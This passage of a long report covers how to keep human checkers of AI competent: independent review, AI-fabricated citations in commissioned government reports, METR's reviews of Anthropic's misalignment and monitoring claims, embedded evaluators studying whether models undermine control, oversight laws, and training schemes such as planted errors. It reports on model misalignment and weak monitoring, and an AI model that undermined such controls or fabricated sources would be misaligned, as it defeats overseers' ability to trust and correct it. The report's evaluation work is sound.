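- Fit is how competent the person is to check the claim.
- Uncertainty is how much about the claim remains unsettled.
- Value is how much depends on whether the claim is true.
- Neglect is higher for claims that few people have checked.
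- Independence is lower if the person shares a laboratory, code or AI models with the source of the claim.
- Gain is how much a check at this level would add to what is already known.
- Cost includes the person's time, access and computing.

Suppose a close colleague of a paper's author scores 0.9 for fit and 0.2 for independence, and an outsider scores 0.6 and 0.9. If everything else is equal, the outsider's priority is 0.54 and the colleague's is 0.18, so the outsider should do the check even though the colleague knows the subject better. The formula is only a starting point, and Zong and Zhang want trials to test whether high scores predict useful checks. Value may be especially hard to estimate for a result that few people understand yet.

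Zong and Zhang discuss two objections to the scheme. The first is that different sciences need different standards of evidence, so they would let each field define its own within a common format. The second is that the record might fill up with poor papers that look more respectable for being listed, so they would make mass submission difficult and mark papers that no qualified person has evaluated. They concede that the scheme would fail if it rewarded the number of checks instead of their quality.

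Another difficulty is that the record would be a public good, like the hospital's published error report. Credit for checks would give researchers some reason to contribute, but only if universities counted it when hiring and promoting. The scheme would make better use of existing experts but might not produce new ones. Beginners could learn from it if they recorded a judgement on a claim and later saw what a more thorough check had found, though Zong and Zhang do not present it as training.

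## Independent checking of AI claims in government and regulation

Governments buy much of their analysis from consultants, who now use AI to help write it. They also regulate AI companies based partly on what those companies report about their own systems. Officials can rarely repeat the work behind either kind of claim, so they depend on people with no stake in the answer to check it.

### AI errors in reports that governments commission

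In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors, including invented publications and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

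Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Rudge was not reassured, because in places Deloitte had replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claim had never rested on any particular source.

Anyone could have exposed the invented titles by searching for them, as with the fake legal cases, but neither Deloitte nor the department did so before publication. Rudge noticed them because he knew the field well enough to be surprised by them. Checking the review was not his job, and he could read it only because the department had published it.

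In a similar case in Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a health staffing plan. In November 2025 a local news site, the Independent, found that the plan cited research papers that do not exist. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations. Both documents were public, but confidential briefings have no outside readers to check them, so these cases reveal little about how often AI errors reach ministers.

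### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders have a harder time checking what an AI company reports about its own systems, because most of the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm, including through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

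METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its review of that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A conclusion based on limited capabilities becomes less secure as models become more capable.

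The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This kind of checking requires access as well as skill, because an equally skilled person reading only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

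Reviewers with access to the evidence also need enough skill to see what is wrong with it. METR (2026) earlier reviewed Anthropic's argument that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

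METR had much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. After seeing the private data, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

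METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

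### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has loosened its terms for outside evaluators. In September 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit METR's summary of tests on the model Claude Opus 5.5. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

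OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will work inside the company, each with an agreed scope: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

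| Evaluator and company | Access | What the company can remove or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, misalignment review | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, research-speed study | Interviews and internal data for eleven weeks | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR at Anthropic, new arrangement | Six staff with employee-like access | Can require limited redactions, but cannot veto |
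| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, reviewing alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. This difference may already matter, since on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the study, which could prevent a definite finding. Apollo could complain publicly because its agreement lets it explain the limits of its work. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken an inconclusive study for a reassuring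 one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need to be inside the company while it is developing a model. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and no test of the finished product can reveal those. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the METR review supports the argument.

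#### Are these checks independent?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

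METR takes no cash from the companies for its assessments, but it accepts free access to their models, access that Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to a donor organisation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. METR reports on its website that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. With that much money from elsewhere, METR probably does not need any one company's goodwill to survive, but it does need the company's permission to do its assessments.

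METR's record is some evidence against the harsher version of this criticism. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in one year and disclosed the redactions that hid its own best evidence. But METR has agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time. A harder test would be whether METR would say that the company should stop selling a profitable model. METR could publish that finding but could not make the company act on it.

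The SAFE AI Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would answer to the government, so a company could not end the arrangement if it disliked their findings. The bill would also make developers liable for harm their models cause third parties through unintended actions. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.

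Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when it suspects a breach or a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

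### Who would do the checking for the public

A legal right of access is of little use to a government without people who understand what they find. The US Congress once had such people on its own staff at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from each chamber oversaw the office. The office consulted outside experts and interested parties for each study, and it produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

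Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, when it had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. The new Republican majority had promised to cut spending, including spending on Congress itself. Critics argued that universities and other agencies could supply the same advice, and that the office's studies often took too long to be useful in a debate. Supporters replied that a lobbyist can always supply an expert, and that Congress needed its own staff to judge which expert to believe. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen it by funding it again.

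No single body replaced the Office of Technology Assessment. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, mostly by drawing on existing research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The team started with about 50 people and has since grown considerably. The GAO can demand records from federal agencies, but it has no general right to inspect an AI company's unreleased models.

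Specialist AI bodies are newer and mostly small. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, including lawyers and policy specialists. In 2024, Congress allotted up to $10 million for the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Donors have committed about seven times as much, $71 million, to the nonprofit METR, though they may pay it over several years. Such checking is largely a public good, so governments have good reason to fund it, but in the United States charitable donors currently seem to supply much of the money.

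Governments have trouble recruiting technical experts because AI companies pay more. The normal ceiling on American civil service salaries is just under $200,000 a year, and Britain's institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to £145,000. Anthropic was then advertising many research jobs in the United States at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Some people accept lower pay because they want to do public work. Others take a government post for a few years before moving to a company, and they may hesitate to offend a future employer. This is one reason for rules about how soon people can move from government to industry.

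Regulators can also lose expertise quickly. In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration dismissed staff who reviewed medical devices, including specialists in AI software, and within days asked many of them to return. Review fees from device makers had helped fund some of those jobs, so dismissing the reviewers did not save taxpayers their full salaries. Such fees are one way to make companies pay for checks without letting them choose the checker.

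### Laws that require a human overseer

Officials who use AI systems, such as a caseworker who receives a recommendation to refuse a benefit, are responsible for much of the checking in government. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that are fully automated. The EU's data protection authorities interpret this to mean that an agency cannot avoid the rule by having someone routinely approve the system's output. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

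The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in policing, hiring and public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

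The EU AI Act's strictest oversight rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage with a watchlist. At least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The two checks are not fully independent if both people start from the machine's proposed match. For other high-risk systems, Article 26 requires whoever uses them to assign oversight to people with the same competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

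These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

#### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people being able to judge a machine's advice, which they often can't do. People miss errors in the advice, as experiments with doctors have since confirmed, and Green cited evidence that they also override good advice.

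Green also objects that the requirement can do harm even when officials try to follow it. An agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews its output, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a fault they had little chance of catching. Suppose a caseworker has to approve 60 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The agency can record that a human made every decision, even though the caseworker had only seven and a half minutes for each, which may be too little to read the file, let alone investigate a doubtful recommendation.

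Green proposed requiring the agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the system. Evidence about the caseworker's oversight might come from a trial with planted errors, run at the speed the office intends to work. If caseworkers missed most of the errors, the agency would have to give them more time, train them better or do without the system.

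Defenders of oversight laws can answer that competence depends partly on what the law requires. If an employer needs a competent overseer before it can use a system, it has a reason to pay for training, and universities and professional bodies have a reason to offer it. Airlines pay for simulator practice because regulators ground pilots who have not done it. Many people oversee AI badly today, and on this view that is a reason to require better oversight.

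This works in aviation because the requirement is specific, but Article 26 does not define the "necessary" competence or require a test of it. An employer might therefore just send existing staff on a short course, which may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi's trial were still misled after 20 hours of training. Technical standards or court rulings could make the requirement more demanding. Green's proposal would too, because agencies would have to hire or train overseers who could pass a test. The first of the European rules take effect in December 2027, and it will not be clear until after then whether they create demand for real expertise or mainly for certificates.

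## Proposals for keeping human checkers competent and the evidence for them

Europe's oversight rules call for competent people but don't explain how to train them or keep them in practice. Doctors, teachers, economists and regulators have made eight main proposals. They address different failures: experts losing a skill, beginners never gaining it, professions offering too few training posts, and employers having too little reason to pay. A subsidy for training posts, for example, wouldn't help a senior radiologist who has stopped searching scans.

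The most useful test of a proposal is whether people who follow it perform better without the AI afterward than people who don't, but researchers have rarely run this test.

| Proposal | Failure it mainly treats | Evidence from later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Lost skill | Indirect and conflicting |
| Recording one's own judgement first | Lost skill, automation bias | Argued for only |
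| Planted errors and test sets | Lost skill that nobody has noticed | Some from mammography, without comparison groups |
| Simulated practice | Lost skill, skill never gained | Some, but not for checking AI |
| Supervised AI use in training | Skill never gained | Small trials with residents |
| Hints before answers | Skill never gained | A large trial with school pupils |
| Public money for training posts | Too few posts | Argued for only |
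| Licensing, recertification and liability | Too little reason to pay | Argued for only |

### Regular work without AI

Experts could keep their skills by regularly working without AI. For example, a hospital could switch off its AI software for one session in ten, or a law firm could have its lawyers research one matter a month without AI. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a review, recommends that doctors set aside time for such practice. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 84% of 118 lung specialists from ten countries saw a need for training sessions without AI, and 70% supported formal rules such as a minimum number of unassisted procedures. AI was still uncommon in their specialty, so few of them had long experience to judge from.

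The argument for having experts do some work without AI is that people keep the skills they practise. Pilots' practice rules rest on the same reasoning. But the colonoscopy doctors in the Polish and Japanese studies all did some of their work without AI, and detection fell only in the Polish study. Neither study assigned doctors different amounts of unassisted work, so neither can show how much practice is enough.

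If an AI tool helps patients, having doctors work without it to maintain their skills puts the patients they examine at a disadvantage. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and did 44% less reading. At those rates, a programme that screened 100,000 women and examined a tenth of them without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers in that round than if it used AI for everyone. Some of these would turn up later and some might never have done harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. Even so, the women examined without AI would bear the risk, while most of the benefit from the radiologists' practice would go to later patients.

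This objection is weaker where the tool has not been shown to help. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software on than off. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Newer models may help more.

Doctors can practice finding disease unaided without depriving patients of the software's help. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then look at the software's marks before signing the report. This takes longer, but the software can still catch cancers the radiologist missed. Colonoscopy is harder, because the doctor cannot easily inspect the bowel twice. Software that flagged a polyp only after the doctor had moved past it might preserve both the practice and the benefit, but it would need its own trial.

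### Recording one's own judgement first

Several medical writers recommend that doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* suggests recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking at the cases where a correct first decision became a wrong final one.

| | Radiologist right before seeing the AI's answer | Radiologist right afterwards |
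|---|---|---|
| 950 scans where the AI is right | 815 | 915 |
| 50 scans where the AI is wrong | 35 | 15 |
| All 1,000 scans | 850 | 930 |

With the AI, accuracy rises from 85% to 93%, which is a clear success for patients. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, the radiologist would have been right 70% of the time alone and is right only 30% of the time with it. A hospital that kept only the final decisions could not tell that its radiologist had given up 20 correct answers.

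Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not reliably protect people from being misled by it. In the dermatology experiment that Liu reanalysed, participants answered first, and misleading advice still lowered their accuracy. The proposal more plausibly keeps doctors in practice, since they still do the whole task. Trattner's proposed experiment would test whether that practice improves later judgement.

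If reading a scan with AI takes two minutes and reading it unaided and then comparing answers takes five, doing the unaided reading for every scan would more than double the reading time. Doing it for a random tenth of scans would add 15%. Hurried doctors might also enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's, though a record of poor first answers would at least expose this.

Doctors should probably hide their first judgement from the AI as well as record it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a doctor's mistaken preliminary diagnosis can lead a model to make the same mistake, and the model's agreement then seems to confirm the diagnosis. The paper suggests that doctor and model each record a judgement before either sees the other's, but presents this as a hypothesis.

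### Planted errors

For 25 years, airports have used planted errors to measure how often their staff catch them. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing Threat Image Projection, which adds fake images of guns and other threats to X-rays of real bags.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted images. The system added a fictional threat to the images of 2.9% of bags. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately showed whether the threat was fictional, and if it was, the screener examined the real bag again without it. Planted threats keep screeners from getting used to seeing no threats, and European rules require extra training for anyone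 whose catch rate falls too low.

Scores on planted images reflect real skill to some extent. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found them 79% of the time. Screeners who scored one standard deviation better on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. For an average screener, that would mean going from 79% to about 85%.

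#### How many errors an employer would have to plant

The number depends on how precisely the employer wants to know the catch rate:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected catch rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or about 62 planted errors per person. A margin of 5 points would require about 246.

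The table shows how long it takes to collect 62. The screener's figure is based on the airport's average of 345 planted images every six months. The other two figures are illustrative.

| Checker | Planted errors a week | Time to reach 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage screener | 13 | 5 weeks |
| Radiologist with 200 scans a week, 2% with a planted error | 4 | 4 months |
| Lawyer checking 5 briefs a week, 5% with a planted error | 0.25 | 5 years |

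Sixty-two errors give a rough measure of one person but are not enough to rank colleagues whose skills are similar. Psychologists call a test reliable if differences in scores mostly reflect real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores is real and the rest is noise. Buser and colleagues found that reaching 0.7 took 93 planted images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. They confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of the test:

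new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the old reliability and k is the new test length divided by the old. With 62 images, reliability would have been between 0.43 and 0.61. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, and reaching that level took 214 images on average.

Detecting a loss of skill is harder still. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one radiologist's catch rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 290 planted errors before the fall and 290 after. If it pooled the results of 20 radiologists, each would need only about 15 in each period. Planted errors therefore work better for monitoring a department than for judging its members, especially in professions with small caseloads.

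#### Objections to planting errors

Screeners may learn to recognise the planted images. Buser and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of the images at one airport looked unrealistic, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method. Average catch rates rose above 90% during the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they kept seeing the same objects. Scores near the maximum no longer separated good screeners from very good ones, so the test needed more images to stay reliable. The airport's system also did not measure false alarms, so it could not distinguish screeners who were good at detecting threats from those who simply flagged many bags.

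Planted errors could also make people distrust a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) put errors into 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams. Their 577 participants used the AI less after seeing more errors. An employer could limit this distrust by planting errors less often and, as airports do, revealing each one immediately.

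In a hospital, a planted error would be a false statement by the software, such as a rating of "clear" on a scan that shows a tumour. If the system then failed to withdraw it, a patient could be harmed. Planting errors in past scans mixed into the day's work avoids that risk. But people can plant only the kinds of error they know about, so a high catch rate is weak evidence of how often the AI and its checkers both overlook a mistake.

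### Test sets for mammogram readers

British breast screening tests readers separately instead of hiding test cases in their real work. Every reader must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that supplies 60 difficult cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Readers learn how they did on each case. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires each radiologist's results to be compared with their real screening record every year. National training centres offer individual tuition to radiologists with a specific problem.

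The tests are useful because real results arrive slowly. Fewer than one woman in a hundred screened has cancer, and a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round. *Look how far we have come*, an account of a similar scheme, notes that audits of real cases can take several years to show whether a reader meets national standards.

Chen and colleagues describe PERFORMS, a test for breast imaging readers, as an accurate reflection of real performance, which is fair for groups but too strong for individuals. Between 2013 and 2016, English readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for other readers. But across all readers, the correlation between cancer detection on the test and in real screening was only 0.18. A very low score is a good reason to look into a reader's work, but it does not establish that the reader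 is unsafe. Michalopoulou, Darker and colleagues (2025), in *Breast imaging readers' performance in the PERFORMS test-set based assessment scheme*, found extremely low cancer detection in 2.7% of the readers in an international trial.

Whether taking the tests improves readers is less clear. Chen and colleagues report that 317 readers called back fewer women in their next regular test after taking an optional set designed to reduce false alarms. But these readers had volunteered, and the cases in the two regular tests differed. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that those who caught more cancers on the test also improved more in real screening (a correlation of 0.69). But readers with more false alarms on the test also improved more, so some of them may have found extra cancers simply by calling back more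 women.

The same cases can test AI software. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, a study funded by the AI company Lunit, an AI system read 600 PERFORMS cases that human readers had also read. A hospital with such data could pick out the cases its AI gets wrong and count how many of them its readers get right.

### Simulated practice

In simulation training, a checker works through past or invented cases, some with wrong AI advice, and then learns which answers were right. A review of AI in treating sepsis, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a version for science teaching that keeps a verified copy of an independently established answer and introduces a single known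 error into another copy. Recalculating the quantities from the original inputs then shows where the two versions diverge. The paper says the method would need validation with clinical cases before being used in patient care.

The best evidence for training beginners through simulated practice comes from the trial by Kumar and colleagues, in which people practised empathetic responses and AI corrected their attempts. Airlines rely on simulators to keep experienced pilots in practice. Neither example shows that simulated practice helps a doctor catch AI errors months later.

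At four minutes each, 250 cases a year would take a radiologist only about 17 hours, or two working days. Building a good collection takes more work, because experts have to establish the right answers and replace cases that people have memorised. But hospitals can share a collection, so Catalini and colleagues want governments to broaden access to simulated practice and to treat verified answers as a public good.

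The main objection to simulation is that doctors who know a session contains errors will look for them, while the difficulty at work is staying alert when errors are rare. Simulation is better at teaching people to recognise an error than at making them look for one, so it complements planting errors in daily work.

### Supervised AI use in training

Some educators would let beginners use AI but have an expert examine how they use it. Rousse and Scapini call this "AI-calibrated apprenticeship". They want human mentors to bring AI into training in ways that build judgement instead of bypassing it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively.

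Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed a more specific method for supervisors in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025. When a trainee has used AI on a case, the supervisor asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and reasoning, then for the evidence behind the diagnosis and the tool. The supervisor also gives feedback and advises the trainee on how to use AI next time. The first question would expose a resident who had copied a flawless note from an AI system.

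Hong's and Fu's trials with ultrasound residents give the idea modest support, though neither could separate the effects of the AI and the extra teaching. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no detectable improvement once the AI was taken away, which suggests that access to a tool alone teaches trainees little.

Five ten-minute discussions a week would take about 40 hours of a supervisor's time a year for each resident, and they may be the first thing a busy hospital drops. The method also depends on supervisors who learned the work without AI. Their successors can ask the same questions but may be worse at judging the answers.

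### Hints before answers

A tool can also make beginners attempt the work themselves. It could ask a junior lawyer which facts matter, then suggest a line of cases, and supply the precedent only after the lawyer has tried to find it. Of the eight proposals, this one has the best evidence from a later test without AI. In Bastani's trial, pupils who got hints had no detectable loss of learning, unlike those with ordinary access to GPT-4.

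The trial covered only school mathematics, and it does not show that hints teach more than ordinary practice or help anyone catch an AI's mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied a task closer to checking. It compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's plan for a piece of writing, with errors inserted into some of the plans. Participants were generally less accurate when the plan contained errors, and some of the differences between the methods could have been due to chance. The study did not test participants later without AI.

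Hints cost little to build, but they slow the work down. A student who wants to learn may accept that, but a junior employee with a deadline can open another chatbot and ask for the answer. So the employer would have to set aside time for learning, and either clients would wait or someone else would do the urgent work.

### Public money for training posts

None of these methods helps people who never get a post. Where employers have too little reason to pay for beginners, a government can pay instead. Medicare does this for medical residents, and spent about $16 billion on it in 2020. Many American hospitals train more residents than Medicare supports, presumably in part because residents do useful work. If AI made that work less valuable, hospitals would probably cut the posts without public support first.

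A levy makes employers share the cost of training beginners. In Britain, employers with an annual pay bill above £3 million pay a levy of 0.5%, which they can spend on approved apprenticeships. Suppose a profession has 50,000 members who earn £80,000 on average, and takes on 1,500 beginners a year, each of whom trains for three years. If each beginner costs £30,000 a year more than their work is worth, training them would cost the profession £135 million a year, or about 3.4% of its pay bill. Firms that train nobody would also pay the levy, so they would no longer save money by hiring people whom others had trained.

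The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before Britain's apprenticeship levy began to 376,000 in the year after, and employers spent much of the money on courses for existing staff. In January 2026, the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21, including the apprenticeship for solicitors. A levy meant to train human checkers would have to pay specifically for beginners' posts.

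A subsidy for training posts can pay for posts that employers would have offered anyway, or for posts in which beginners learn little. The surgical trainees Beane studied, for example, spent most robotic operations watching. A funder could encourage employers to teach by making part of the money depend on how well trainees perform without AI, though employers might then take only the candidates most likely to do well.

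### Licensing, recertification and liability

Regulators could require professionals to prove their competence. American radiologists already answer at least 52 online questions a year to keep their board certification, while most American lawyers only have to attend courses. A test like the radiologists' could include some cases to solve without AI and others that come with wrong AI advice. Professionals would then need practice to keep their licence, and employers would have a reason to provide it, as airlines do for pilots.

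This would be expensive for professions with many specialties, since a test for tax lawyers would be little use for criminal lawyers. It could also reduce the number of checkers if experienced people retired to avoid the exam. The PERFORMS scheme avoids some of this harm by responding to low scores with advice and training.

Liability works by making errors expensive. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives some support to the idea that this makes people more careful. Participants declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no advice, but only 1% of the time when they saw AI advice. With money at stake, those who saw the advice declined 7% of the time, overrode the advice more often, and gave more correct answers. Stakes therefore helped, but people were still much less willing to admit doubt than they were without advice. The experiments tested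 how careful people were when making a decision and did not test their skill.

A threat of liability can also backfire. If courts blame a doctor more for overriding correct advice than for following wrong advice, the doctor is safest agreeing with the machine. Liability also gives firms more reason to employ checkers than to train them.

### Which skills deserve the cost

Professions cannot afford to preserve every skill that AI makes less necessary. For checking, a year of practice is worth its cost when

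N × e × (c₁ − c₀) × H > K

- N is the number of AI outputs a person checks in a year, and e is the share that are wrong.
- c₁ and c₀ are the person's catch rates with and without the practice.
- H is the harm that catching one error prevents.
- K is the yearly cost of the practice.

Suppose a radiologist checks 10,000 scans a year, the AI makes a serious error on 1% of them, and $15,000 of practice a year raises the share of these errors the radiologist catches from 40% to 60%. The radiologist then catches 20 more errors a year, at $750 each. If the AI improves until only 0.02% of scans contain a serious error, the radiologist catches only 0.4 more errors a year with the same practice, at $37,500 each. That price might still be worth paying to find a cancer early, but not to correct a badly worded report.

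Practice at checking whether a legal case exists adds almost nothing to the share of errors caught, because software can do the lookup. Training time is better spent on reading the case and judging whether it fits the client's facts. Searching an unmarked scan is also worth practising, as long as AI systems still miss things that people find.

Checkers also need to know which test would expose an error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a hidden defect in an AI agent's code had often checked the code, but their generic checks produced no evidence of the defect. Others had the evidence but misread it. More time or suspicion would not have helped them much without a better idea of what could go wrong.

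*Deskilling dilemma*, a medical commentary, argues that AI can change doctors' skills without eroding them, as their work shifts towards supervising AI and checking its output. But it also warns that doctors who focus mainly on AI results may get worse at taking a patient's history and at noticing when advice conflicts with the patient's values. These skills are worth protecting even if the AI reasons perfectly, because it cannot account for a symptom nobody asked about.

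The editorial *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* warns that surgeons could lose the ability to work without AI at all. Preventing that is more demanding than keeping them able to check AI, because working through an outage takes the whole skill at full speed, while checking may take only part of it. A hospital that can postpone planned operations until its software is running again has less reason to pay to maintain the whole skill than one that treats emergencies.

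### Whether a small reserve of experts would be enough

Appiah points out that reserve skills need only exist somewhere in the system. This suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which most professionals rely on AI and a small group stays fully competent without it. How small the group can be depends on what it has to do.

Auditing takes few people. To estimate an AI error rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, experts would need to read about 9,500 randomly chosen scans without AI, by the same formula as for planted errors. One person reading 40 scans a day would take about a year. If a country audited 20 such products after each of four important updates a year, and two experts independently read every sampled scan, it would need about 160 experts. It would need the same number whether it took one million scans a year or 40 million.

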